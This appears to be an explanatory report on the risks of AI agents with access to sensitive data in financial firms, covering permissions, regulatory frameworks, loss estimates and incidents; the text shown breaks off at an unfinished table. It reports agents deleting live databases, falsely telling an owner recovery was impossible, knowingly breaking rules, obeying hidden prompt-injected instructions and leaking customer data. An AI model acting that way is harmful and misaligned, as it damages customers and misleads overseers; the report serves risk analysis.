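# AI agents with access to sensitive data and IT systems in financial firms: how harm arises and how it can be limited

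## What an AI agent in a financial firm is and what it can touch

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through software tools. Banks, insurers, asset managers and payment companies use agents to search documents, write software, prepare market analyses, detect fraud and handle routine paperwork. For most of this work, an agent needs access to the firm's systems, where customer details, trade secrets and passwords are often stored near the data the task requires. This access means that even an agent with a simple job can do serious damage. It may make a mistake, an outsider may manipulate it, or it may knowingly exceed the limits the firm has set. Firms try to limit the damage by restricting what agents can access, checking their actions automatically, and giving people the means to approve, monitor and stop those actions.

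Official terms for AI agents are not yet settled. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a June 2026 consultation report from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), uses "agentic AI" for systems that perform complex and extended tasks autonomously, often with limited human oversight. The FSB coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and its publications are not binding. In July 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *The Mills Review*, whose foreword describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

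### One run, step by step

Suppose a bank's lending department wants to find out which small-business borrowers have not yet sent in their annual accounts and remind them by email. Supervisors use "materiality" to mean how much a use of AI matters to a firm's viability, critical operations and legal obligations. This task has low materiality, since skipping it for a month would not threaten the bank's survival.

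An employee types the goal. A program around the AI model then combines the goal, the firm's standing instructions and a description of each available tool into a text for the model. The model generates a plan from this text: list the open loans, look in each borrower's folder, find a contact address for any borrower whose accounts are missing, and write the reminder.

A tool call is one request to another system. The model writes a short structured text that names a tool and fills in the details, for instance a search of the document store for one borrower's latest accounts. The model has no direct access to the store, so the surrounding program attaches a credential (a password, key or token that proves who or what is making the request) and sends the request on. The store checks the credential, looks up the permissions for that identity, and either returns the files or denies the request.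 A permission is a right to read, change, send or execute something.

The program adds the result to the model's text, and the model generates the next step from all the text so far. If the folder is empty, the next call may go to the email system, in case the borrower sent the accounts as an attachment. If the store denies access, the model may try to get the same information another way. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another tool call, or until the program reaches a limit on time or steps. According to the Financial Stability Board, an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards its goal and can go wrong at any of them.

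Unlike an ordinary script, an agent follows a sequence of steps that nobody wrote in advance. When the agent requests data, the permission check tests whether the identity it uses is allowed to make the request, usually without any information about the purpose. If the agent's credential opens all the loan folders, the document store will return the folder of a borrower who has nothing to do with the task.

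A predictive model may handle data as sensitive as an agent's, but it leaves any action to staff. The Financial Stability Board describes a large regional bank whose machine-learning models look for early signs of cash-flow trouble among small and medium-sized borrowers and raise an alert. Staff then contact the borrower and perhaps restructure the loan. In 2022, the bank identified more than 95% of the bad loans in this group at least three months before the borrowers had difficulty with repayments. A false alert can still hurt a customer if staff trust it too much, but the models cannot send a letter or change a credit line. An agent that made the same kind of error could act on it directly.

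### Whose permissions the agent uses

One way a firm can give an agent permissions is to create an identity for it, much as it would open an account for a new piece of software, and attach the permissions to that identity. The reminder agent, for example, might be allowed to read loan folders and send mail from one departmental address. In principle, the bank can grant only the permissions the task requires, a rule security engineers call least privilege. The bank can also see in its logs which actions the agent took. One weakness is that people who share the agent may get information from files they aren't allowed to open. If a trainee without access to a folder asks the agent a question, the agent can use its own access to answer from that folder.

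Alternatively, the firm can let the agent act with the permissions of the employee it works for. A trainee then can't use the agent to open files that the trainee couldn't open directly. But the agent can also do everything else that the employee's account allows, including through rights left over from earlier jobs that the employee never uses. Unless the firm records the agent's involvement separately, its logs will list actions the employee never saw under the employee's name.

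Firms wrote many of their existing permissions with people in mind. A loan officer may have access to thousands of customer files but open only the relevant ones, out of professional habit, lack of time or fear of dismissal. It is risky to assume that an agent with the same account will show the same restraint. The FSB's June 2026 draft guidance advised firms to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". The final guidance of 15 October dropped the phrase, as CNA reported in *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, and instead warned that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

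### The systems on the other end

An agent's reach is everything its permissions let it read, change or send, directly or through other systems. The most obvious connection is to document stores, which hold contracts, internal reports, customers' papers and sometimes a password saved in a spreadsheet. Customer databases add account details and histories. An agent with read-only access to these systems can still include what it reads in an answer or an email.

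Email lets outsiders put text in front of an agent, and it may let the agent send text out. A large insurer in the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) case studies uses AI to read about 4,000 enquiries a month from sales staff to its underwriters, and to draft a preliminary assessment from the client information in each. Drafting takes about 45 seconds, whereas the simpler cases used to take a working day. The underwriting team reviews the drafts. The FSB does not call this system an agent, but the example shows how much personal information can pass through an ordinary mailbox.

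Code repositories, which hold the source code of a firm's software, deserve more attention than discussions of finance usually give them. The same insurer used AI to write six million lines of code in 2025. An agent with permission to change code can affect any system that later runs that code, including systems for which the agent has no credential. Most people would worry first about payment interfaces, which accept instructions to move money, and firms have been slow to open these to agents.

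These systems also connect to one another. Agents commonly reach them through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another, and a request to one system may trigger work in several more. Some agents also pass tasks to other agents. An agent may therefore be able to affect much more than the list of tools the firm has given it shows.

### How far firms have gone

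The broadest of the recent surveys is also the oldest, and its data are already old for this technology. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 52% of financial firms were actively adopting agentic AI, with 29% piloting it and 23% at the more mature stages, which the Centre calls scaling and transforming. Adoption was higher among young technology-based firms (fintechs) than among traditional institutions, at 57% and 45%. According to Fintech News Switzerland, the sample included 203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions, and the Centre gathered responses between October 2025 and January 2026.

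More recent figures come from the fourth Bank of England and FCA survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. Of the firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Firms could report more than one arrangement for how much freedom their agents had. Agents that support human decisions were in use at 80% of firms, agents that could execute actions within predefined rules at 46%, and agents that need human approval for certain actions at 22%. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and finish actions with little real-time human involvement.

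The difference between 52% and 80% is not evidence of growth. The British figure rests on 105 firms out of 196 respondents, and Legal 500 cautions in *AI In Financial Services* (2026) that the results describe the participants and not the whole sector. Adoption was far lower in Hong Kong, where a November 2026 study found that 13% of financial institutions had adopted agentic AI and 56% planned to, according to the news site HK01, in *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*. The researchers collected their data between January and July, so timing explains little of the gap with Britain. Differences in who answered and in what each survey counted as an agent probably explain more.

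The word "autonomy" is just as ambiguous. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms had given them autonomy. This could be consistent with the 2% in the British survey if the Alliance counted as autonomous any agent that acts without a person confirming each step. The British survey's 46% is more useful for judging possible harm because it covers agents that change things, not only those that advise.

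In the British survey, the most common agents were tools for office productivity and coding. About 16% of firms used agents for automated communication with customers. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to in the coming year. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin reads the survey as evidence that firms are reluctant to hand over high-impact decisions. That seems right, but an agent can have wide access without making such decisions. A coding agent, for example, may be able to change the software that approves loans.

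A firm can let an agent read widely while controlling what it changes. For example, a large international bank described in the Financial Stability Board's report built an agent that looks for new patterns of fraud. The bank already had AI systems monitoring more than 80 million signals a day, including card payments, transfers and digital banking activity. The agent runs continuously on the bank's data platform and core banking infrastructure. It assesses how serious a suspicious pattern is, analyses the context and proposes a detection rule. No new rule takes effect until the fraud analytics team has reviewed and approved it.

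The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. The FSB credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period in 2025. It is hard to tell from a before-and-after comparison how much of that fall the agent caused, because fraud losses also change for other reasons. The approval step guards against a bad rule that would block honest customers' cards, but it doesn't control what the agent reads while preparing its proposal.

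Traders at some large banks and broker-dealers use another kind of agent, which analyses several sources of market data in real time to compare hedging strategies (ways of offsetting a possible loss), but the trader still decides. The Bank of England, a central bank rather than a typical financial firm, has 2,000 agents across 5,800 employees and expects to have 5,000, according to Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*. Someone has to decide which data and systems each agent can access.

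### What can go wrong

The Financial Stability Board's June draft lists the risks that come with agents. Unauthorised actions are those an agent takes without the required approval. Some are illegal or unethical, and they may be difficult or impossible to reverse. Erroneous actions can result from a badly specified goal or missing information, and may appear only once the agent is working in live systems. Data breaches happen when an agent exposes or alters sensitive data, either because an attacker exploits it or because it fails to recognise the data as sensitive. Connected systems can be disrupted when an agent malfunctions, when an attacker takes it over, or when several agents interact in ways that nobody foresaw.

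The draft adds three risks that largely overlap with these: people cannot watch every decision in real time as the number of agents grows, agents may mishandle private data, and traditional security controls may miss attacks on agents or evasion by them. The final version keeps the four main outcomes, as PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) shows. It also notes that an agent's capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, so a firm's assessment at launch can go out of date even if the model stays the same.

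This list sorts harm mostly by what happens. To prevent harm, a firm also needs to know the cause, and the same event can have very different causes. Suppose the reminder agent emails one borrower's accounts to a stranger. It may have made a mistake and confused two companies with similar names. Or a document in the folder may have contained hidden instructions to forward the files, which the agent followed as if they came from the bank. This is a form of manipulation that security researchers call prompt injection.

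The remaining possibility is a knowing breach. The bank's instructions forbid sending accounts outside the firm, and the agent repeats this rule in its own working notes, but it sends the accounts anyway because that completes the task. "Knowing" here means only that the agent had the rule among its information and used it in planning, which leaves open whether the agent is conscious. An instruction to check the recipient's name twice might well catch a confusion between two companies, but it would do little to stop an agent that breaks a rule it has already taken into account.

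## Why a minor task can carry a large risk

Before deploying an agent, a firm must decide how much testing, restriction and supervision it needs. The task's importance to the business is a poor basis for that decision, because an agent that handles paperwork may hold a credential for the same customer database as one that approves loans. Judging by importance would give credit decisions and payments close attention and paperwork little, which works tolerably well for software that can only do its own job.

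### Materiality and risk

In its June 2026 draft, the Financial Stability Board distinguishes materiality from risk under Sound Practice 5, which covers how firms assess their uses of AI. A firm assesses both a use's materiality, meaning its importance to the firm's business and legal obligations, and its risk, meaning the features that can harm the firm or its customers. The Board gives the example of an agent that performs a low-materiality task but has access to ICT assets (the firm's hardware, software, networks and data stores) or to a large amount of sensitive data. Such an agent could cause significant harm if it went beyond the purposes, data, systems and actions that the firm has approved for it, whether by accident or intentionally.

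A firm judges materiality by how critical a business line is and how much that line depends on the AI. The draft's example of a narrow administrative task is automated document sorting, which may support even a critical operation. Risk depends on more factors, and a document sorter can rate as high-risk on most of them: the agent's autonomy and capabilities, its access to systems and data, the actions open to it, security weaknesses, dependence on outside suppliers, and whether people can realistically oversee it.

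A minor task can carry a large risk because the harm an agent can do depends on what it can access, not just on how much its task is worth. If a document sorter works perfectly, the bank saves some clerks' time, and extra access doesn't increase that saving. If it only sorts badly, the bank loses roughly what the sorting was worth. But if it copies, deletes or sends out whatever its account can open, the loss depends on what those systems contain.

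The Board defines materiality by what the firm relies on the use for, so a use is not material merely because it could leak customer data and breach the bank's legal obligations. The bank does not rely on a document sorter to keep customer data confidential, and using one makes that duty harder to meet. Some firms may instead define materiality by the damage a failure would do, and their materiality assessments will catch part of the problem. The Board accepts that a firm may assess materiality and risk in a single process, as long as it captures both.

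The final report of 15 October keeps this practice. It calls for "effective and systematic assessment of the materiality and risks" of AI uses, both at the start and afterwards, as quoted by PYMNTS. More now depends on the risk rating because, according to CNA, the Board added that more intensive human oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. A bank that rates its document sorter as low-risk because sorting is unimportant would likely give it few approval triggers and little oversight.

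There is some evidence from inside the industry that agents do act outside their set limits. In one of the final report's case studies, a large life insurance company found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files, DIGIT reports. These tests show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in daily work.

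The Financial Stability Board observes that firms often begin with AI in non-critical operations and move to critical ones as they become comfortable with it. This is sensible if the early uses are also harmless. But if a pilot agent runs on an employee's full account, the bank takes a large risk when it has the least experience with agents. The Board describes firms repeating their assessments at intervals and after events such as an incident or a decision to extend a use to critical operations. A change in an agent's access should also prompt a reassessment. If the bank gives its document sorter an email tool, the task is still minor, but the agent can now send what it reads outside the bank.

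### A worked example

Suppose a bank's agent files 2,000 customer documents a day, 250 days a year. A clerk paid $30 an hour would need about a minute for each document, so the agent saves the bank roughly $250,000 a year. It puts 1% of the documents in the wrong folder, and each error costs $5 of staff time to find and correct. The 20 errors a day therefore cost $100, or $25,000 a year. A manager who considers only the task would conclude that the agent is a good bargain and needs little more than an occasional spot check.

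But the agent's account gives it access to the records of all 1.2 million customers. If every record leaked and each cost the bank $20 in investigation, notification, compensation and fines, the total would be $24 million. If the chance of such a leak is 0.5% a year, the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is $120,000 a year. That is nearly five times the cost of misfiling and almost half of what the agent saves.

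All these figures are assumptions, but a real bank could easily replace some of them with facts. It could count the documents and the records the account can open, and measure the error rate by checking a sample. The $20 cost per record and the 0.5% yearly probability are much weaker estimates. The expected loss is the number of records multiplied by the cost per record and the yearly probability, so doubling any one of these doubles the expected loss.

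| Assumption changed, with the others as before | Cost of a full leak | Expected loss per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | $24 million | $120,000 |
| Yearly chance of 0.1% instead of 0.5% | $24 million | $24,000 |
| Yearly chance of 2% instead of 0.5% | $24 million | $480,000 |
| Cost of $5 per record instead of $20 | $6 million | $30,000 |
| Account opens 2,000 records instead of 1.2 million | $40,000 | $200 |

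If the other figures stay the same, the expected loss from a leak exceeds the cost of misfiling whenever the yearly chance of a leak is above about 0.1%. At a 0.5% chance, the same is true whenever a leak costs more than about $4.17 per record. These thresholds are more useful than the $120,000 figure. Agents are too new for a bank to have a long record of losses from them, so nobody can justify choosing 0.5% over 0.3%. It is easier to judge whether the chance is above 0.1%.

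The calculation simplifies both kinds of loss. A leak of a few thousand records is probably more likely than a leak of all of them, so a fuller estimate would include leaks of different sizes. Misfiling can also cost more than staff time, since a document in the wrong folder may reach the wrong customer. If this happened to 50 of the 5,000 documents misfiled each year, at a cost of $500 each, the yearly cost of misfiling would double to $50,000.

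A yearly average also doesn't show when the losses occur. Misfiling costs about the same every month, so the bank will notice if it gets worse. A full leak costs $24 million in the year it happens, but at 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 5%. The manager will therefore most likely see ten years without a leak and may conclude that the agent is safe.

In the last row of the table, only the account's access is different. If the agent could read only the records of the 2,000 customers whose documents arrive that day, it would do the same filing with the same saving, and the worst leak on any day would cost one six-hundredth as much.

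### A breach before AI agents

The same pattern, without an AI agent, caused one of the largest data breaches in American banking. In March 2019 an outsider broke into systems that Capital One, a bank, rented from Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing provider. She exploited a misconfigured web application firewall, a program that filters the traffic arriving at a website. Her requests made the firewall fetch the temporary credentials of its own account and return them to her. That account had permission to list and read data stores that held years of credit card applications.

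The attacker copied information about roughly 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Capital One found out in July, after a tip from outside the bank. The firewall did not need permission to read old card applications in order to filter traffic. Without that permission, the stolen credentials would have been far less useful to her.

In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. It faulted the bank for moving major operations to the cloud without first setting up effective ways to assess the risks. Capital One later agreed to pay $190 million to settle a customer lawsuit.

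The fine and the settlement together come to about $2.50 per person. This excludes the bank's own spending on the investigation and any business it lost, but it suggests that $20 per record may be too high for a very large breach. At $2.50, the filing agent's expected loss from a leak would be $15,000 a year, less than the cost of misfiling. The reason to treat the agent as high-risk would then be the size of a single loss, which would still be $3 million, as much as misfiling costs in 120 years. Smaller breaches tend to cost more per record, because legal and investigation costs do not fall in proportion to the number of customers.

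A person directed each step of the theft, and the firewall could not plan anything. An agent with the same permissions could be taken over in the same way. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* reports that the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have warned of this. If a firm gives an agent broad access to do its job, whoever takes over the agent inherits its "excessive privileges". Unlike the firewall, an agent could also misuse those permissions without an attacker directing it.

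### How a ranking by importance goes wrong

Suppose the bank rates each use of AI from 1 to 4 by importance and sets controls to match. A model that sets credit limits gets a 4, so a specialist team tests it every quarter. The filing agent gets a 1, so it needs only a signature at launch and a short yearly review. As a result, the specialists, who are best able to spot the problem, never check what the filing agent's account can open.

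The bank can fix this by rating risk on the same scale and basing controls on the higher of the two ratings. The filing agent, rated 1 for materiality and 4 for risk, then gets the controls for a 4. Under the Financial Stability Board's draft, both ratings are relevant to the level of control, but each firm decides how to combine them.

With other common methods of combining the ratings, low importance can offset high risk. The average of 1 and 4 is 2.5, which would put the filing agent in the middle of the bank's list. If the bank multiplies the ratings instead, the agent scores 4 out of a possible 16, the same as a use rated 2 for both. Either way, the bank could correctly rate the agent's access as dangerous and then overlook that danger because the combined score hides it.

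Taking the higher rating means that an important use with narrow access also gets strict treatment. This is usually justified, because the failure of an important use is harmful in itself, but the controls should depend on whether importance or access led to the rating. The bank needs a fallback for when its credit-limit model stops working. The filing agent hardly needs one, because clerks can file by hand for a week, but it does need a narrower account and a check on which records it opens. The bank should therefore record the reason for each rating alongside the number.

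The risk rating also depends on whether the bank measures risk before or after applying controls. The Financial Stability Board describes firms assessing both inherent risk (before controls) and residual risk (after controls). Suppose that controls on the filing agent reduce the yearly chance of a full leak from 0.5% to 0.05%, and the expected loss from $120,000 to $12,000. If the bank looked only at the residual risk, it might reclassify the agent as low-risk and remove the controls to save money, which would bring the original risk back. The bank should use the inherent rating to decide how much control the agent needs, and the residual rating to help judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

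### The OCC's four tiers

In November 2026 the OCC published a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use generative and agentic AI, without adding new requirements. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify a use by those consequences, how much agency it has given the system and how closely people oversee it, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

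*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the fullest list of factors a bank may consider. They include the consequence of a decision, whether anyone can reverse it, and its effect on customers and finances. Others are the system's autonomy, how well people can explain its output, and its provenance, such as whether the bank or a supplier built it. The remaining factors are the sensitivity of the data, the scope of the permissions and the connections to other systems. The filing agent would score badly on these last three.

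The OCC's framework sorts uses into four illustrative tiers, with Tier 4 the lowest risk and Tier 1 the highest. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes a Tier 4 use as one that exposes no customer or financial data and stays under human control, and a Tier 1 use as one that could affect customers or finances and gives the AI significant autonomy. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Tier 1 a little more narrowly, as partially or fully autonomous uses with a high consumer or financial impact. The OCC prescribes no scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier.

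The filing agent does not belong in Tier 4, because its account exposes 1.2 million customers' records and nobody approves each filing. Whether it belongs in Tier 1 depends on what counts as impact. An examiner who considered what could happen if the agent failed or someone misused it would see a possible $24 million leak and choose Tier 1. One who considered only its normal output might choose Tier 3, because putting a document in a folder has almost no effect on a customer. The first reading fits the OCC's main principle better and explains why the scope of permissions is one of the factors.

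The filing agent is riskier than the drafting model in the OCC's illustration. The two may look alike because the filing agent starts no transactions and handles only internal paperwork. But the OCC describes the drafting model as "limited to" drafting assistance, while nothing limits the filing agent's account to filing. A drafting assistant that could search every customer's records would pose the same problem.

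Another weakness of the tiers is that human control counts towards a lower-risk tier. The bank might have an employee approve every batch of filings and then argue that the agent has little autonomy. The employee would be checking where the documents go, but the agent could still read any record in the database. The approvals could not move the agent to Tier 4, which also requires that no customer data be exposed, but they could move it out of Tier 1 without making a leak much less likely.

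### Whether every agent ends up in the top tier

Almost every useful agent needs access to something sensitive. If that alone puts an agent in the top risk tier, 45 of a bank's 50 agents might end up there, and the rating would no longer help the bank decide where to send its few specialists. Employees who have to treat everything as critical may also stop checking anything carefully. The problem would get worse as firms find more uses for the technology. In a July letter on the draft guidance, the trade association GFMA (2026) told the Financial Stability Board that generative and agentic AI were already expanding the ways its members use AI.

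This is a good argument against rating agents by whether they have sensitive access, but a much weaker one against rating them by how much they have. A bank can count the records an agent can open, judge how sensitive they are, and check whether the agent may only read them or may also change and send them. It can also estimate how quickly staff could undo any damage. If the filing agent can open 1.2 million records and send email, it belongs in the top risk tier. It is less dangerous if it has no email or other way to send data out, though data may still leave through a connected system. If it can open only 2,000 records a day and a leak would cost at most $40,000, it could be placed in a lower tier.

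If most of the bank's agents still land in the top tier after this grading, a likely reason is that the bank gave them broad accounts because that was the quickest way to get them running. Their ratings are then accurate, and the bank can move agents to lower tiers by reducing their access. Unlike a ranking by importance, this grading also gives the team behind each agent a reason to ask for fewer permissions, since a lower tier means fewer checks and delays.

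Some agents need wide access. An agent that searches for new patterns of fraud has to read many customers' accounts, so it belongs in the top tier however carefully the bank sets it up. Within that tier, the bank can rank agents by their estimated losses and start with the largest. It can also consider whether a control is worth its price. Paying $500,000 a year to remove an expected loss of $120,000 makes sense only if the bank cares a great deal about avoiding a single loss of $24 million. A small bank that such a loss could ruin might well pay, while a large one might look for a cheaper control. The OCC's tiers allow this choice because they don't prescribe fixed controls.

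The cost of control also need not rise in proportion to the number of agents in the top tier. A bank can build one system to log and restrict what its agents read and use it for all 50, so protecting each additional agent costs far less than protecting the first. Human review is harder to share across agents, so its cost would rise most as the top tier grows.

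## Harm by mistake

A bank's filing agent can delete the wrong records or send a customer's papers to a stranger even when nobody attacks it and nothing in its task conflicts with the bank's rules. At every step, the agent acts on its interpretation of the task and of the systems around it, and either interpretation can be wrong. Clerks make the same mistakes, but they usually work slowly enough for a colleague to notice.

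An agent can cause an accident by reading a vague instruction too broadly, working in the wrong environment or account, deleting something to get past an obstacle, or putting sensitive data where it does not belong.

### Vague instructions and wrong targets

An employee might ask an agent to delete duplicate contracts without saying what counts as a duplicate. A colleague would know that a signed contract and its unsigned draft are not duplicates, but the agent has to infer this from the instruction and the files. If it infers wrongly, it may delete the signed copy.

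*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from programming. A user asks for a script that appends one file to another and can run several times without adding the same lines twice. The agent meets that condition by emptying the source file after copying it. The merged file is correct, so a test of the result passes, and the user may not notice that the source file is empty until someone needs it.

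An agent can cause damage by carrying out a clear instruction on the wrong system. Firms test changes in a staging environment, a copy of their systems that customers do not use, before making them in production, the live version. The two are easy to confuse because the copy has to closely resemble the original. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that an agent had mistaken production for a test environment and destroyed a live database. The agent ran on Claude Opus 5, an AI model from Anthropic, and had unrestricted rights. Backups restored only part of the data.

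An agent can also act on the wrong folder. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in a handful of cases that summer. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained the most common cause in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. The users had given the company's coding agent, Codex, full access without a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what a program can touch. To set up a temporary folder, the model tried to change the setting that points to the user's home folder, but it deleted the home folder instead. In a bank, an agent might similarly confuse two subsidiaries of one client that have almost identical names.

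### Deleting an obstacle

Agents often run into obstacles such as a locked file, an expired password or a server that refuses a request. Few employees would keep using an agent that gave up each time, but the quickest way past an obstacle is sometimes to delete it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for GPT-5.6 that the model may look for alternatives and take destructive actions instead of asking the user.

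In 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was working in the staging environment when it hit a problem with a credential, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, but the volume held the production database. In an explanation quoted in Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked.

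According to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found a long-lived access token on the user's machine, and the token gave it access to everything in the customer's Railway account. Tokens with narrower access were available, but Railway's setup process did not make that option obvious.

The deletion took place on 24 April. PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and some could not find records for people arriving to collect cars (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). The deletion also made the backups look unavailable, so the loss at first seemed permanent. But Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters, and it recovered the data. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that PocketOS's founder confirmed the recovery on 27 April.

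A well-known earlier case is harder to classify. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported that a coding agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody may change the software. The database held business contacts and belonged to Jason Lemkin, an investor who had been building an application with the agent for nine days. The agent's access rights let it change live data, and Lemkin's instructions were the only restriction. According to SFist (2025), these included an order to show him all proposed changes before making them.

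The instructions were clear, so vagueness does not explain this deletion. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but an explanation that a model generates after the event is weak evidence of the cause. The logs of a mistake and of a knowing breach can look the same. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. Replit recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. An owner who believed the agent might have given up on data that still existed.

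### Sensitive data in the wrong place

Staff usually notice a missing database within hours. They may never notice a disclosure, because every tool call involved can succeed.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A personnel officer asks the agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, based on emails and shared documents. The agent finds the candidate's background check and includes sensitive details from it in the update.

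A bank's agent could make the same mistake when it summarises a loan file for an outside property valuer. The valuer needs the address and the building plans, but the file also holds the borrower's record of missed payments. If the employee has asked for a complete summary, the agent may include that record too.

### Errors over a long run

If each step has the same chance p of an error, and errors occur independently, the chance that all n steps in a run go right is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1%, this is 4.9% for 50 steps and 39% for 500.

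However, real errors tend to cluster. Guo and colleagues ran each of their office tasks five times. Their most careful agent disclosed protected information in 32.5% of the tasks on the first run. If each run had independently carried a 32.5% chance of a leak, the agent would have leaked information at least once in 86% of the tasks over five runs. The actual figure was 46.0%, because many of the leaks occurred in the same tasks.

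Those were repeated runs, but errors probably cluster within a single run too. An agent that misreads its task at step 3 may act on the misreading until step 500. Suppose one run in ten starts with such a misreading and has a 1% chance of error at each step, while the other nine have none. The average error rate is still 0.1% per step. Over 500 steps, only about 10% of runs would contain an error, but each of those would contain about five on average.

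This makes a bank's pilot tests more useful, because a kind of task that goes wrong repeatedly is likely to go wrong in the pilot too. But one run without a leak is weak evidence that a task is safe. Of the tasks that the most careful agent completed without a leak on the first run, a fifth had a leak in at least one of the next four runs.

### Steps that nobody can undo

Most errors cost little if someone can reverse them. Let q be the share of steps that nobody can undo, L the loss from an error at such a step, and c the cost of correcting an error at any other step. If a run has n steps, each with the same probability p of an error, the expected loss is n × p × [q × L + (1 − q) × c].

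Suppose a run has 50 steps, with p = 0.1%, and one step in 50 is permanent, so q = 2%. If a permanent error costs $50,000 and any other costs $5, the expected loss is about $50 per run. A model that made half as many errors would reduce this to $25. Cutting the permanent share to 0.1% with the original model would reduce it to less than $3. With that lower share, even an agent that made ten times as many errors would cost about $27 per run.

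In the formula, halving the share of permanent steps reduces permanent errors by as much as halving the error rate. In practice, the share of permanent steps matters more because the bank can change it, often by a large factor. The bank can only estimate the error rate, which depends heavily on a model it usually buys from a supplier.

Whether an action can be undone often depends on the system that carries it out. Before the PocketOS accident, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse it. Deletions through Railway's API, which the agent used, took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

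*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls by agents of Anthropic's customers appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic classified the calls with its own model, and nearly half came from software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version. The irreversible share would be much higher for an agent that writes to borrowers all day. Delays and backups cannot undo the harm once a stranger has read a customer's file.

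### Why no bank is among the cases

There appears to be no public, documented case of a bank's or insurer's own agent accidentally destroying or leaking data in live operation. The Financial Stability Board's final report describes a life insurer whose agent tried to delete files, but the insurer found the problem in testing. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters story, says that no bank has been affected by "such incidents". That phrase refers to agents escaping their controls, so the statement does not rule out mistakes such as an agent sending a customer file to the wrong recipient.

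Banks have been more open about problems with their customers' agents, which they can report without admitting a fault of their own. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) reports that banks have found such agents in customers' accounts, sometimes acting outside their instructions.

Firms have reasons to keep their accidents quiet. Publicity may drive customers away or invite lawsuits, and a detailed account of what an agent could access would help attackers. A firm can report a serious incident to its supervisor in confidence, and may not need to report a small one. Some firms may not know that an accident has happened. The Indian Express' *SBI data breach* reports that outside AI agents entered the systems of several Indian organisations, thought to be largely financial, and that none of the organisations detected it. An accident by an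 agent with a valid account could be even harder to spot.

The closest public case involves accounting software. In January 2025, a Sage Group customer asked the company's AI assistant for a list of recent invoices and received data from other customers' accounts, according to a source cited in Landymore's *Accounting Firm's AI Caught Telling Customers About Each Others' Financial Records*. Sage took the assistant offline for several hours and called the problem a "minor issue" that had shown unrelated business information to very few customers. It denied that any invoices were exposed. The fault may have been in the software around the model rather than the model itself.

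### How often agents make these mistakes

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* identified 188 incidents between September 2023 and May 2026 in which AI systems harmed organisations without an attacker. A count of public cases cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many runs went without incident. Cyera also has a commercial interest in such findings, since it sells security products for AI.

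Researchers can properly measure harm by mistake by giving agents simulated work. To build VeriHarm-Bench, Chen and colleagues had AI models make small changes to ordinary programming tasks, leaving a limit unstated or giving the agent more discretion. Each task has two automatic tests that the agent can't see. One checks whether the agent did the job, and the other checks for one particular kind of harm. The researchers then gave 150 of these tasks to four agents that had not helped build them.

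| Agent | Completed the task | Completed it but caused the harm | Completed it without the harm |
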